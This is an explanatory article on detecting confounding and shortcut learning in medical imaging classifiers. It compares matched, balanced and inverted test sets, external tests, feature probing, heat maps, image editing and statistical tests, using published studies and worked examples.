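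The researchers removed people from the sample until brain size was no longer significantly correlated with sex. This excluded 46% of the sample in the grey matter analysis and 40% in the white matter analysis. In much of the grey matter analysis, the classifier then performed better, even though it had lost a useful cue and had fewer training examples.

For example, suppose a brain region takes up a larger share of the brain in men than in women with equally large brains, and a classifier treats a larger share as evidence that the person is a man. If the region's share also shrinks as brains get larger, men with large brains and women with small ones will be hard to classify.

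| Group | People | Classified correctly | Kept after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with large brains | 80 | 60% | 20 |
| Men with small brains | 20 | 90% | 20 |
| Women with large brains | 20 | 90% | 20 |
| Women with small brains | 80 | 60% | 20 |

The same classifier is 66% accurate on all 200 people and 75% accurate on the 80 who remain, because the 120 discarded people all came from the two difficult groups.

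Snoek and colleagues illustrated the effect with the most extreme of 1,000 simulated datasets. Balancing raised accuracy from 0.589 to 0.801, and the classifier misclassified 75% of the people discarded to balance the data but only 20% of those kept. In the real scans, too, it was correct significantly more often for the people kept than for those discarded. In a more general simulation, however, balancing improved on the uncorrected result only when the confounder contributed little to the prediction, and accuracy stayed at chance when the signal contained almost no genuine information.

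They call the increase a bias, and it is one if the aim is to estimate accuracy in the original sample. But in the example, 75% is the correct accuracy for a population where brain size is unrelated to sex and half the people of each sex have large brains. Accuracy was lower in the original sample because brain size masked some of the classifier's ability.

Snoek and colleagues balanced the whole dataset before dividing it into training and test sets, so their classifier also learned from an easier sample. Subsampling only the test set prevents this because the model doesn't change. However, as the example shows, the matched test set may still contain a different mix of people who are easy and hard to classify. The within-stratum AUC avoids this problem if the selection within each stratum is random. Once the test set is final, comparing the model's errors on discarded and retained people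 from the same stratum would show whether the selection favoured easy ones.

In the published version (2019), the researchers conclude that, of the methods they tested, only subtraction estimated on the training data alone appears to control properly for confounders. The UK Biobank results of Chyzhyk and colleagues are evidence against using it as the sole check. After the same kind of subtraction, their age predictions were off by an average of 8.23 years, worse than the 7.12 years from shuffled data, even though the balanced test sets showed that the scans still predicted age.

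### Balanced and inverted test sets

A balanced test set removes the association that a model learned in training, whereas an inverted one reverses it. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, used both to compare methods of training networks on confounded data. They planted a strong association in three sets of training images:

- Handwritten digits, where 95% of the low digits (0 to 4) had thin lines and 95% of the high digits had thick ones.
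- Chest X-rays from the public CheXpert collection, where 95% of the patients with pleural effusion were men and 95% of those without it were women.
- Retinal scans, where an artificial filter that imitates acquisition noise mostly accompanied drusen, small deposits under the retina.

Their simplest remedy, rebalancing, shows the network the rare combinations more often during training. The most consistent remedy uses rebalancing too, but also splits the network's features into one part for the disease and another for the confounder, and penalises any statistical dependence between the two, measured by distance correlation.

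| Images | Training | AUC, original | AUC, balanced | AUC, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Ordinary | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Digits | Rebalanced | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Digits | Rebalanced with penalty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Chest X-rays | Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Chest X-rays | Rebalanced | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Chest X-rays | Rebalanced with penalty | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
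| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Retinal scans | Rebalanced | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Retinal scans | Rebalanced with penalty | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

For the chest X-rays, ordinary training gave the same AUC on the original and balanced test sets. This doesn't show that the model was free of confounding, because the original test set came with the dataset and didn't have the planted 95% association that could have inflated its AUC.

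An earlier study by the same group, *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (Müller, Fay and colleagues, 2024), includes the missing comparison. The researchers also planted a 95% association between sex and effusion in CheXpert, and they tested the network on held-out images with the same association. Its AUC was 0.985 on those images, 0.805 on a balanced test set and 0.458 on one with the association reversed.

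The three results differ because the test sets contain different pairs:

| Pairs compared | Same association as training | Balanced | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with effusion, woman without | 90% | 25% | Under 1% |
| Two people of the same sex | 9.5% | 50% | 9.5% |
| Woman with effusion, man without | Under 1% | 25% | 90% |

If the patients in the three sets were otherwise alike, the AUCs imply that the network ranked the case above the control in about 99% of pairs with a male case and a female control, 91% of same-sex pairs, and 41% of pairs with a female case and a male control. It was good at detecting effusion among people of the same sex, but more often than not it ranked a healthy man above a woman with effusion. The balanced AUC of 0.805 averages these figures, so it doesn't show either result.

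An inverted test set can therefore distinguish a confounded model from one that is merely weak. A weak model whose scores do not depend on sex would have about the same AUC on both test sets. In the 2026 benchmark, two of the other remedies had AUCs of 0.83 and 0.82 on the balanced chest X-rays, but 0.64 and 0.77 on the inverted ones. A developer choosing by the balanced AUC alone would have picked the more confounded network.

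Few hospitals will have the training association exactly reversed, so the inverted AUC is better read as a stress test than as a forecast of performance. It can also be hard to obtain from a real archive, because it requires the combinations of diagnosis and confounder that the confounding made rare. Researchers who already have a balanced test set can instead report its two cross-stratum AUCs (female cases against male controls, and male cases against female controls).

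The benchmark also shows that networks with the same design can differ widely in how much they rely on the confounder. Müller and Berens trained each network five times on different parts of the data. With ordinary training on retinal scans, the standard deviation of the AUC was 0.01 on the original test set but 0.15 on the inverted one. A good result on the inverted set may therefore not hold after the model is retrained.

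### Planted noise and different makes of scanner

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, added faint random noise to chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions to imitate the traces that acquisition devices leave in an image. In the training images, they correlated the noise with collapsed lungs in the X-rays and with malignancy in the photographs, varying the strength of the association. They then tested the networks on images where noise was equally common in both classes and measured the gap in sensitivity between cases that fit the training association and cases that contradicted it.

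| Planted association in training | Sensitivity gap, chest X-rays | Sensitivity gap, skin images |
|---|---|---|
| None (no noise) | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| 75% | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 85% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 95% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On chest X-rays, the gap grew steadily with the association. At a 100% association, the networks detected all the cases in one group and none in the other. On skin images, a gap did not always show that the networks had learned the confounder. Networks trained without any noise could not have learned it as a sign of cancer, yet their gap was 0.41, larger than the gap for networks trained with a 75% or 85% association. Boland and colleagues suspect that the noise destroyed useful texture in the test images.

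Real scanners can cause the same ambiguity. In *Name that manufacturer*, Biondetti, Gauriau and colleagues (2020) collected 782 head CT scans, half from General Electric and half from Siemens machines. A small network identified the manufacturer with 98% to 99% accuracy. The researchers then inserted artificial spheres resembling tumours into half the scans from each manufacturer, in easy, medium and hard versions, and trained larger networks to detect them.

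Networks trained only on GE scans had AUCs of 0.987, 0.974 and 0.957 on new GE scans at the three levels of difficulty, but 0.919, 0.826 and 0.784 on Siemens scans. In the hard version, sensitivity was similar on GE and Siemens scans (93% and 89%), but the share of healthy brains that the networks correctly cleared fell from 83% to 46%.

Scanner make was not a confounder in this training data, which contained no Siemens scans. But if a hospital used its Siemens machine for most of its cases and its GE machine for most of its controls, the higher scores on Siemens scans would inflate the AUC on a random test set, and matching on make would lower it. The drop would correctly show that the scores depend on the scanner. It would not mean that the network had learned to associate Siemens with tumours, and the remedy would be to add Siemens scans to the training data.

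The size of the effect is uncertain. Biondetti and colleagues trained about 300 networks, many of which failed to learn the task, and reported the best six for each condition. Networks trained only on Siemens scans did not show the reverse pattern. In the easy and medium versions, they did slightly better on GE scans than on Siemens ones.

### Missed confounders and false alarms

Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, found an accidental example of residual confounding in 460 MRI examinations from three scanners. A processing error had left the liver image empty in 115 of them. A model detected cirrhosis on one scanner with an AUC of 0.726 when its training data included other patients from that scanner, and 0.171 when that scanner was left out. Both figures compare patients within a single scanner, so the within-stratum AUC of 0.726 would have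 seemed acceptable and the error would have gone unnoticed. An AUC as far below 0.5 as 0.171 suggests that the model had learned a pattern from the other two scanners that was reversed on the third.

Pritha and colleagues then planted similar errors in 10%, 25% or 50% of one scanner's examinations, either at random or more often in advanced disease. The errors barely affected the results of ordinary cross-validation, in which the training data included every scanner.

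The check can also miss a confounder that researchers have recorded correctly. This happens if the random test set lacks the association that the model learned, as in the CheXpert benchmark, so researchers should first confirm that the confounder predicts the disease in the random test set. It can also happen if matching discards many hard cases or controls, because the easier test set may raise performance by as much as removing the confounder lowers it. The within-stratum and cross-stratum AUCs would still show then that the model relies on the confounder, provided each stratum has enough people.

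False alarms are most likely when matching leaves a small or unusual test set, as in the income example, or brings in images that are harder for everyone to read, like the noisy skin photographs. If the AUC falls, researchers can look at the model's scores for the controls within one stratum. A model that uses the scanner as a cue will score healthy people differently on different machines, but so will a model that was trained without images from one of those machines. To tell these explanations apart, researchers also need to check whether the scanner was associated with the disease in the training data or missing from it.

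## How matched test sets compare with other checks

Matching works only if the dataset records the confounder and has enough cases and controls that share the same values for it. Many datasets don't meet both conditions, so researchers also use checks that measure how much a confounder could contribute, examine the model's internals, alter its input or analyse its scores. Any of these checks can disagree with a matched test of the same model.

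### The confounder-only baseline

The cheapest check needs neither the images nor the model. It shows how high an AUC the recorded confounders could produce by themselves.

*Evaluating clinical and neuroimaging predictors for cognitive-behavioral therapy outcome in obsessive-compulsive disorder* reports this check, which the researchers ran before relying on brain scans. Age alone predicted patients' response and remission no better than chance. Sex alone predicted remission with a balanced accuracy of 59%, which was not statistically significant. As a precaution, the researchers balanced the sexes in the training data, but not in the test data. A model that still picked up sex from the scans could therefore have benefited from any association between sex and outcome in the test data, which a matched test set would have removed.

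A high baseline AUC doesn't prove that a model uses the confounders. In the earlier two-scanner example, the baseline's AUC on the random test set is 0.80 whether the model uses only the scanner or only the disease. Matching distinguishes the two models. The same ambiguity occurs in real studies. The hip fracture and Parkinson's baselines both had higher AUCs than the models they were compared with, but only the hip fracture model fell to chance after matching.

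A low baseline is reassuring only about the variables in the records. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* offers an alternative for image collections without such records. It uses networks called "detectives" to test for differences in image sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate COVID-19 X-rays from controls, the collection contains that kind of cue. This test found both cues in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other cues, such as differences in how patients were positioned.

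### The external test

An external test can expose a confounder that nobody had considered, because it needs diagnoses from another hospital but no records of the confounders. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) applied one to the kind of COVID-19 model that many teams published early in the pandemic.

Those teams had often taken their cases from one source and their controls from another. DeGrave and colleagues did the same, combining COVID-19 X-rays from scientific publications and websites with controls from the NIH. Matching these cases and controls by source was impossible because no source supplied both. DeGrave and colleagues then built a second dataset from two collections in the Valencia region of Spain. When they trained networks on each dataset and tested them on the other, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70 in one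 direction and from 0.992 to 0.76 in the other.

The researchers considered two explanations for the gap other than confounding. The size of the network did not explain it, because simpler models showed a similar gap. Images in publications may also show unusually obvious disease, but the gap remained when the researchers repeated the test counting Valencia images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

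Confounding is a good explanation for much of the fall in performance, but the test can't show how much, because the hospitals also differed in their patients, machines and image processing. Biondetti and colleagues' networks did worse on an unfamiliar make of scanner, even though scanner make was not a confounder in their training data. A matched test within one hospital avoids most of these differences.

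The remaining external AUC need not come from the lungs either. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at both sites. Such a confounder will inflate the external AUC if it is correlated with the disease in the same direction at both sites, and lower it if the correlation reverses.

In Valencia, the beam entered from the front in 58.1% of images in the COVID-19 collection and 4.7% of controls. Ranking those images by beam direction alone would give an AUC of about 0.77, as high as the better of the two external results. In the other dataset, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction, at 26% in the collection that supplied the cases and 40% in controls, so a network that learned this cue in one dataset would have been misled by it in the other.

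External testing and matching can therefore each miss confounding that the other detects. Zech and colleagues' networks, which were trained on confounded data, did worse in Indiana, but they would have kept the advantage they gained from the confounding if Indiana had shared it. Researchers can cover both possibilities by matching the external test set on any confounders that the new hospital recorded.

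### Probing the model's features

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for the confounder in its features, the numbers it calculates just before making a diagnosis. They keep the model fixed and train a simple predictor of the confounder on those numbers. This requires records of the confounder, but not matched cases and controls.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, probed networks that detect pleural effusion on chest X-rays. The probe estimated patients' ages from the networks' features with an average error of 11.9 years. Guessing the average age gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained to predict age gave an error of 6.4 years. The features therefore contained some information about age, although the networks had not been trained to predict it.

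A model can encode information without using it. To show this, Brown and colleagues trained networks on two altered versions of the data, one with similar ages in cases and controls and one with an age gap of 11.2 years. They measured how strongly each network's errors depended on age:

s = (|β₁| + |β₀|)/2.

Here β₁ is the change in the log-odds of a positive result per year of age among people with effusion, and β₀ is the corresponding change among people without it. A ten-year difference in age multiplies or divides the odds of a positive result by about e^(10s).

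In some networks from both groups, the features encoded age equally well, with probe errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, so probing alone would not have distinguished the groups. Among these networks, s averaged 0.0016 for those trained on balanced data, or a 1.6% difference in the odds per decade of age, and 0.0384 for those trained on biased data, or 47%.

Evidence that a model encodes a confounder can still be a useful warning. Lab Manager's *AI Medical Image Analyses Can Be Biased* describes a Nature Medicine study that linked models' ability to predict demographics to their poorer performance for some groups. A model must encode a confounder to use it, so such a link is plausible across many models, even though encoding proves little about any one of them.

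A probe that finds nothing is stronger evidence, and researchers often use one to check that a correction has worked. In *High-dimensional detection of imaging response to treatment in multiple sclerosis*, a classifier identified the scanner manufacturer from brain measurements with an AUC of 0.768. After the researchers subtracted the confounders' effects, the AUC fell to 0.503.

Another kind of model might still find information about the confounder in the corrected data. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) found in *Confound-leakage* that subtracting a confounder's effect from each input can even add such information. When they tried to detect attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder from speech, with depression as the confounder, the subtraction made detection look more accurate than it was. In a simpler demonstration, they shuffled the inputs of a banking dataset to remove any information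 about the outcome, then subtracted the effect of the outcome itself. A decision tree's AUC rose from 0.48 to 0.99 because the subtraction left tiny differences between the two classes that the tree could use.

### Shortcut testing

Brown and colleagues' main method, shortcut testing, changes how strongly a network encodes the confounder and measures whether its errors change too:

1. Give the network a second output that predicts age from the same features as the diagnosis.
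2. Train many copies. In some, training rewards features that reveal age, and in others it penalises them.
3. Probe each copy for age and calculate s.
4. Calculate the correlation between the probe's error and s across the copies.

A negative correlation indicates a shortcut, because it means networks with less information about age treat age groups more equally. Brown and colleagues trained 125 networks for each effusion dataset and also tested a model that recognises acne in photographs.

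| Task and training data | Age gap, years | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, balanced | Near 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Effusion, original | 3.1 | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, biased | 11.2 | −0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Acne | 18.6 | −0.18 | 0.07 |

The effusion results follow the planted association, which supports the method. Brown and colleagues conclude that the acne model's unequal errors probably have a cause other than a shortcut, such as acne looking different in older people. Their evidence is weak because the acne correlation is almost as strong as the one they count as a shortcut in the original effusion data. With roughly 100 networks, each correlation also has a margin of error of about 0.2.

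Shortcut testing also defines the problem more narrowly. Brown and colleagues call the use of age a shortcut only if it makes errors less equal without considerably improving performance. Matching on age removes any benefit from the association between age and disease, even if a stand-alone screening model might legitimately use that association. A model could therefore pass the shortcut test and still lose AUC on a matched test set.

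A hospital that has bought a finished model can build a matched test set from its own archive, but it can't retrain the model 125 times. Developers can do that, and the retraining also gives them a range of alternative networks to choose from. In a model that detects enlarged hearts, Brown and colleagues found that unequal errors were associated with how strongly the model's features encoded race (correlation 0.47). Some of the alternative networks had more equal errors with no loss of AUC.

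### Heat maps and masking

A heat map colours the parts of an image that contributed most to the model's score. It needs no metadata and can point to a confounder that nobody recorded. DeGrave and colleagues' maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also highlighted the diaphragm, the edges of the image and the letters marking the side of the body.

A heat map shows where a cue is but doesn't identify it. A bright patch over the lungs could reflect pneumonia or the grain a particular scanner leaves in the image. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a system by Bassi and Attux that isolated the lungs before classifying the X-ray. The system's heat maps agreed with the areas radiologists considered important, but Bassi and Attux still found bias between the databases.

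Researchers usually inspect heat maps one image at a time, which makes it easy to pick striking examples. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) compared maps across a whole test set. They used three networks: the one under audit, one trained for the same diagnosis on data balanced by sex, and one trained to predict sex. They ranked image regions by importance to each network. If the audited network's ranking resembles the sex predictor's more closely than the balanced network's ranking would account for, the audited network may be using the patient's sex to make its diagnosis.

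In chest X-rays and brain scans, these correlations changed with the strength of the association between sex and disease in the training data. Reducing the influence of the suspect regions also improved accuracy for the group with the worst results. But this version of the check needs records of sex and enough varied data to train a balanced network, much as matching does. Two networks can also use the same region for different reasons. For example, the outline of the heart may reflect both sex and disease.

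Masking tests more directly which part of the image a model uses. Researchers can cover the lungs and see whether the AUC stays high, which would suggest that the model uses something else, or cover everything except the lungs and see whether the AUC falls. Neither result is conclusive, because pneumonia may come with real signs outside the lungs, and a model may fail on masked images because its training included none. Masking also can't remove a cue that is spread across the image, such as the hospital cue that Zech and colleagues found in most image regions.

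### Editing the confounder

If researchers can change only the confounder in an image, a change in the model's score is strong evidence that the model uses the confounder. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 (the case) and one without (the control). The network's probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to 50% for the control, but fell only from 99.995% to 98.8% for the case. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the control's score by more than the marker did, and none lowered the case's score by more.

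Harder controls might explain a result like this in a matched test, but they can't here because the patient is the same before and after the edit. However, researchers would have to edit the whole test set to measure how much the marker contributed to the AUC, because one pair of images can't show that.

Age and scanner type are harder to edit in an X-ray than a letter in the corner. Generative models can produce plausible versions of a whole X-ray, but they may change the disease as well. When DeGrave and colleagues used one to make control X-rays look like COVID-19 cases, it altered the side markers and made the lungs cloudier. A higher score for such an image could be due to either change.

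Generated images may be more useful for finding confounders than for testing them. In *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-Based Radiologic Image Interpretation Using Generative Pretraining*, Han, Žigutytė and colleagues (2023) trained a model on 515,704 chest X-rays and had it alter healthy images until its classifier detected a disease. The altered images often contained catheters, drains or wires. Three radiologists then found these or other signs of treatment in 82% of real X-rays labelled with heart failure, 42% of those labelled with pleural effusion and 17% of those labelled with a collapsed lung.

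The radiologists did not report how common the same objects were in patients without each disease, so these percentages don't measure confounding. Researchers can still use them to decide what to record, and once someone has labelled the tubes and wires in an archive, they can match cases and controls on them.

### Statistical tests on the scores

Matching often discards most of the available people. Spisak's partial confounder test keeps all of them and needs only each person's score, diagnosis and confounder. Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, tests whether the score S and the confounder z are independent among people with the same diagnosis y:

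P(S, z | y) = P(S | y) P(z | y).

It is not enough to test whether scores correlate with the confounder overall. If cases are older than controls, even a model that responds only to the disease will give older people higher scores on average. The test allows for this in four steps:

1. Model how the confounder varies with the diagnosis.
2. Shuffle the confounder between people many times in a way that preserves this relationship. With a yes-or-no diagnosis, the simplest way is to shuffle ages among the cases and, separately, among the controls.
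3. Calculate R², the share of variance explained, between the scores and the confounder, first with the real values and then with each shuffled set.
4. Take as the p-value the share of shuffled sets with an R² at least as large as the real one.

Spisak applied the test to a model that predicts autism from the brain scans of 866 people, with an AUC of 0.71. The model's scores depended on both the imaging centre and head motion (p < 0.0001 for each). ComBat, the correction that Carretero and colleagues tried on pathology slides, did not fully remove the dependence on centre (p = 0.009), but after ordinary regression the test detected none. Each correction raised the AUC to 0.75. Differences between centres had apparently acted more as noise than as a helpful cue, much like scanner differences in the mixed pairs of a matched test set.

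In simulations with 1,000 people, the test had at least 94% power to detect a confounder that explained about 4% of the variance in the scores. With 100 people, the confounder had to explain about 12% of the variance for the power to reach 75% to 98%. In large samples, the test will flag a dependence too small to matter. Its p-value also doesn't measure how much the AUC would fall.

The test can raise the same false alarm as matching. The pneumonia model described earlier, which misclassified old scars as disease, would fail it because the model's scores rise with age among the controls.

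Spisak also proposes a full confounder test, which examines whether scores and diagnosis are independent among people with the same confounder value. This is close to testing whether the within-stratum AUC is 0.5. A small p-value is desirable here because it means the confounder can't fully explain the association between scores and diagnosis. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* applies both tests to models based on brain scans, as does *On the replicability of diffusion weighted MRI-based brain-behavior models*, which uses head size as the confounder. Small p-values on both tests would indicate that a model depends partly on the confounder and partly on something else.

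### Adjusting the predictions

Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling for effects of confounding variables on machine learning predictions*, also work with a finished model's scores. They divide its performance into a part that the confounders can explain and a part that they can't. One way is to fit three logistic regressions that predict the disease from the confounders, from the scores and from both. Let D² be the share of the deviance (the regression's measure of misfit) that each one removes. Then

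unique to the scores = D²(z, S) − D²(z)

shared = D²(z) + D²(S) − D²(z, S).

Suppose scanner A took 80% of the cases' images and 20% of the controls', with equal numbers of cases and controls. A model that uses only the scanner has a D² of 0.28, all of it shared. A model that detects a genuine sign, present in 80% of cases and 20% of controls on either scanner, also has a D² of 0.28, of which 0.18 is unique and 0.10 is shared. This model has a shared part even though it does not use the scanner, because the sign and the scanner are both associated with the disease. Researchers should therefore look at the unique part and not interpret the shared part as the amount of confounding.

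In *Radiomics side experiments and DAFIT approach in identifying pulmonary hypertension*, Priya, Aggarwal and colleagues (2021) made this kind of comparison for heart MRI scans of 42 patients with high blood pressure in the lungs and 40 controls. Their best model had an AUC of 0.958. Of the four confounders they examined (age, body mass index, body surface area and high blood pressure), age explained the most, but the model's scores still added significantly to it (p = 0.0099, the smallest value possible with 100 permutations). They did not examine smoking or diabetes, which also differed between the groups.

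Dinga and colleagues' approach can be useful even after another correction for confounders. *Predicting long-term outcome in anorexia nervosa* first subtracted the linear effects of confounders such as age and head size from brain measurements, then used the approach to see how much of the resulting risk score's performance those variables could still explain.

Regression keeps the whole sample but relies on assumptions about the trend with age. If there are few older controls, it estimates their scores partly from younger people, assuming that the trend continues. With matching, it would be clear that some older patients had no comparable controls. If risk rises steeply after 70 but the regression fits a straight line, a model that only estimates age may seem to add information beyond age. Dinga and colleagues' method allows more flexible curves, which need more data.

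Adjusting for every available variable does not solve confounding. Sinha and Raamana (2025), in *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think*, argue that researchers should measure the bias that a set of variables introduces, because adjusting for an unsuitable set can make a model worse. Overmatching poses the same danger in a matched test set.

### When two checks disagree

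Recent studies that ran more than one check on the same model show why a single result can mislead. In Sharma's 2026 study of eye and chest images, erasing age and sex from the features lowered every AUC. The drop could have come from a shortcut or from a disease that resembles ageing, and the matched test pointed to a shortcut.

In the liver scan study by Pritha and colleagues (2026), leaving one scanner out of training exposed a processing error that comparing patients within that scanner had missed. Leaving a scanner out resembles an external test. The age baseline cast doubt on Purkayastha's voice model (2026), and narrowing the age range partly eased that doubt, but neither check could reveal that Canadian controls were missing.

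The table compares the checks by the records they need and their most likely errors. A false alarm is a result that indicates confounding when the model does not rely on the confounder.

| Check | Needs metadata | Handles unmeasured confounders | Main false alarm | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched test set | Yes | No | Matched controls are harder to classify | Unrecorded or badly recorded confounders |
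| Confounder-only baseline | Yes | No | Confounders predict the disease but the model does not use them | Confounders missing from the records |
| External test | No | Yes, if they differ between sites | Ordinary differences between hospitals | Confounders that both sites share |
| Probing | Yes | No | The model encodes the confounder without using it | Information that the probe is too simple to find |
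| Shortcut testing | Yes | No | Noisy estimates of unequal errors | Use of the confounder that leaves errors equal |
| Heat maps | No | Sometimes, if they have a clear location | A highlighted area has little effect on the score | Cues spread across the image or inside the diseased area |
| Masking | No | Sometimes, if they lie outside the clinical region | Masked images look unfamiliar to the model | Cues inside the clinical region |
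| Edited images | No, for visible marks | Only after someone has spotted them | The edit also changes signs of disease | Confounders that nobody thinks to edit |
| Partial confounder test | Yes | No | Genuine signs vary with the confounder | Weak dependence in small samples |
| Adjusted predictions | Yes | No | Scores and confounder overlap because both go with the disease | Confounders whose effect the regression models badly |
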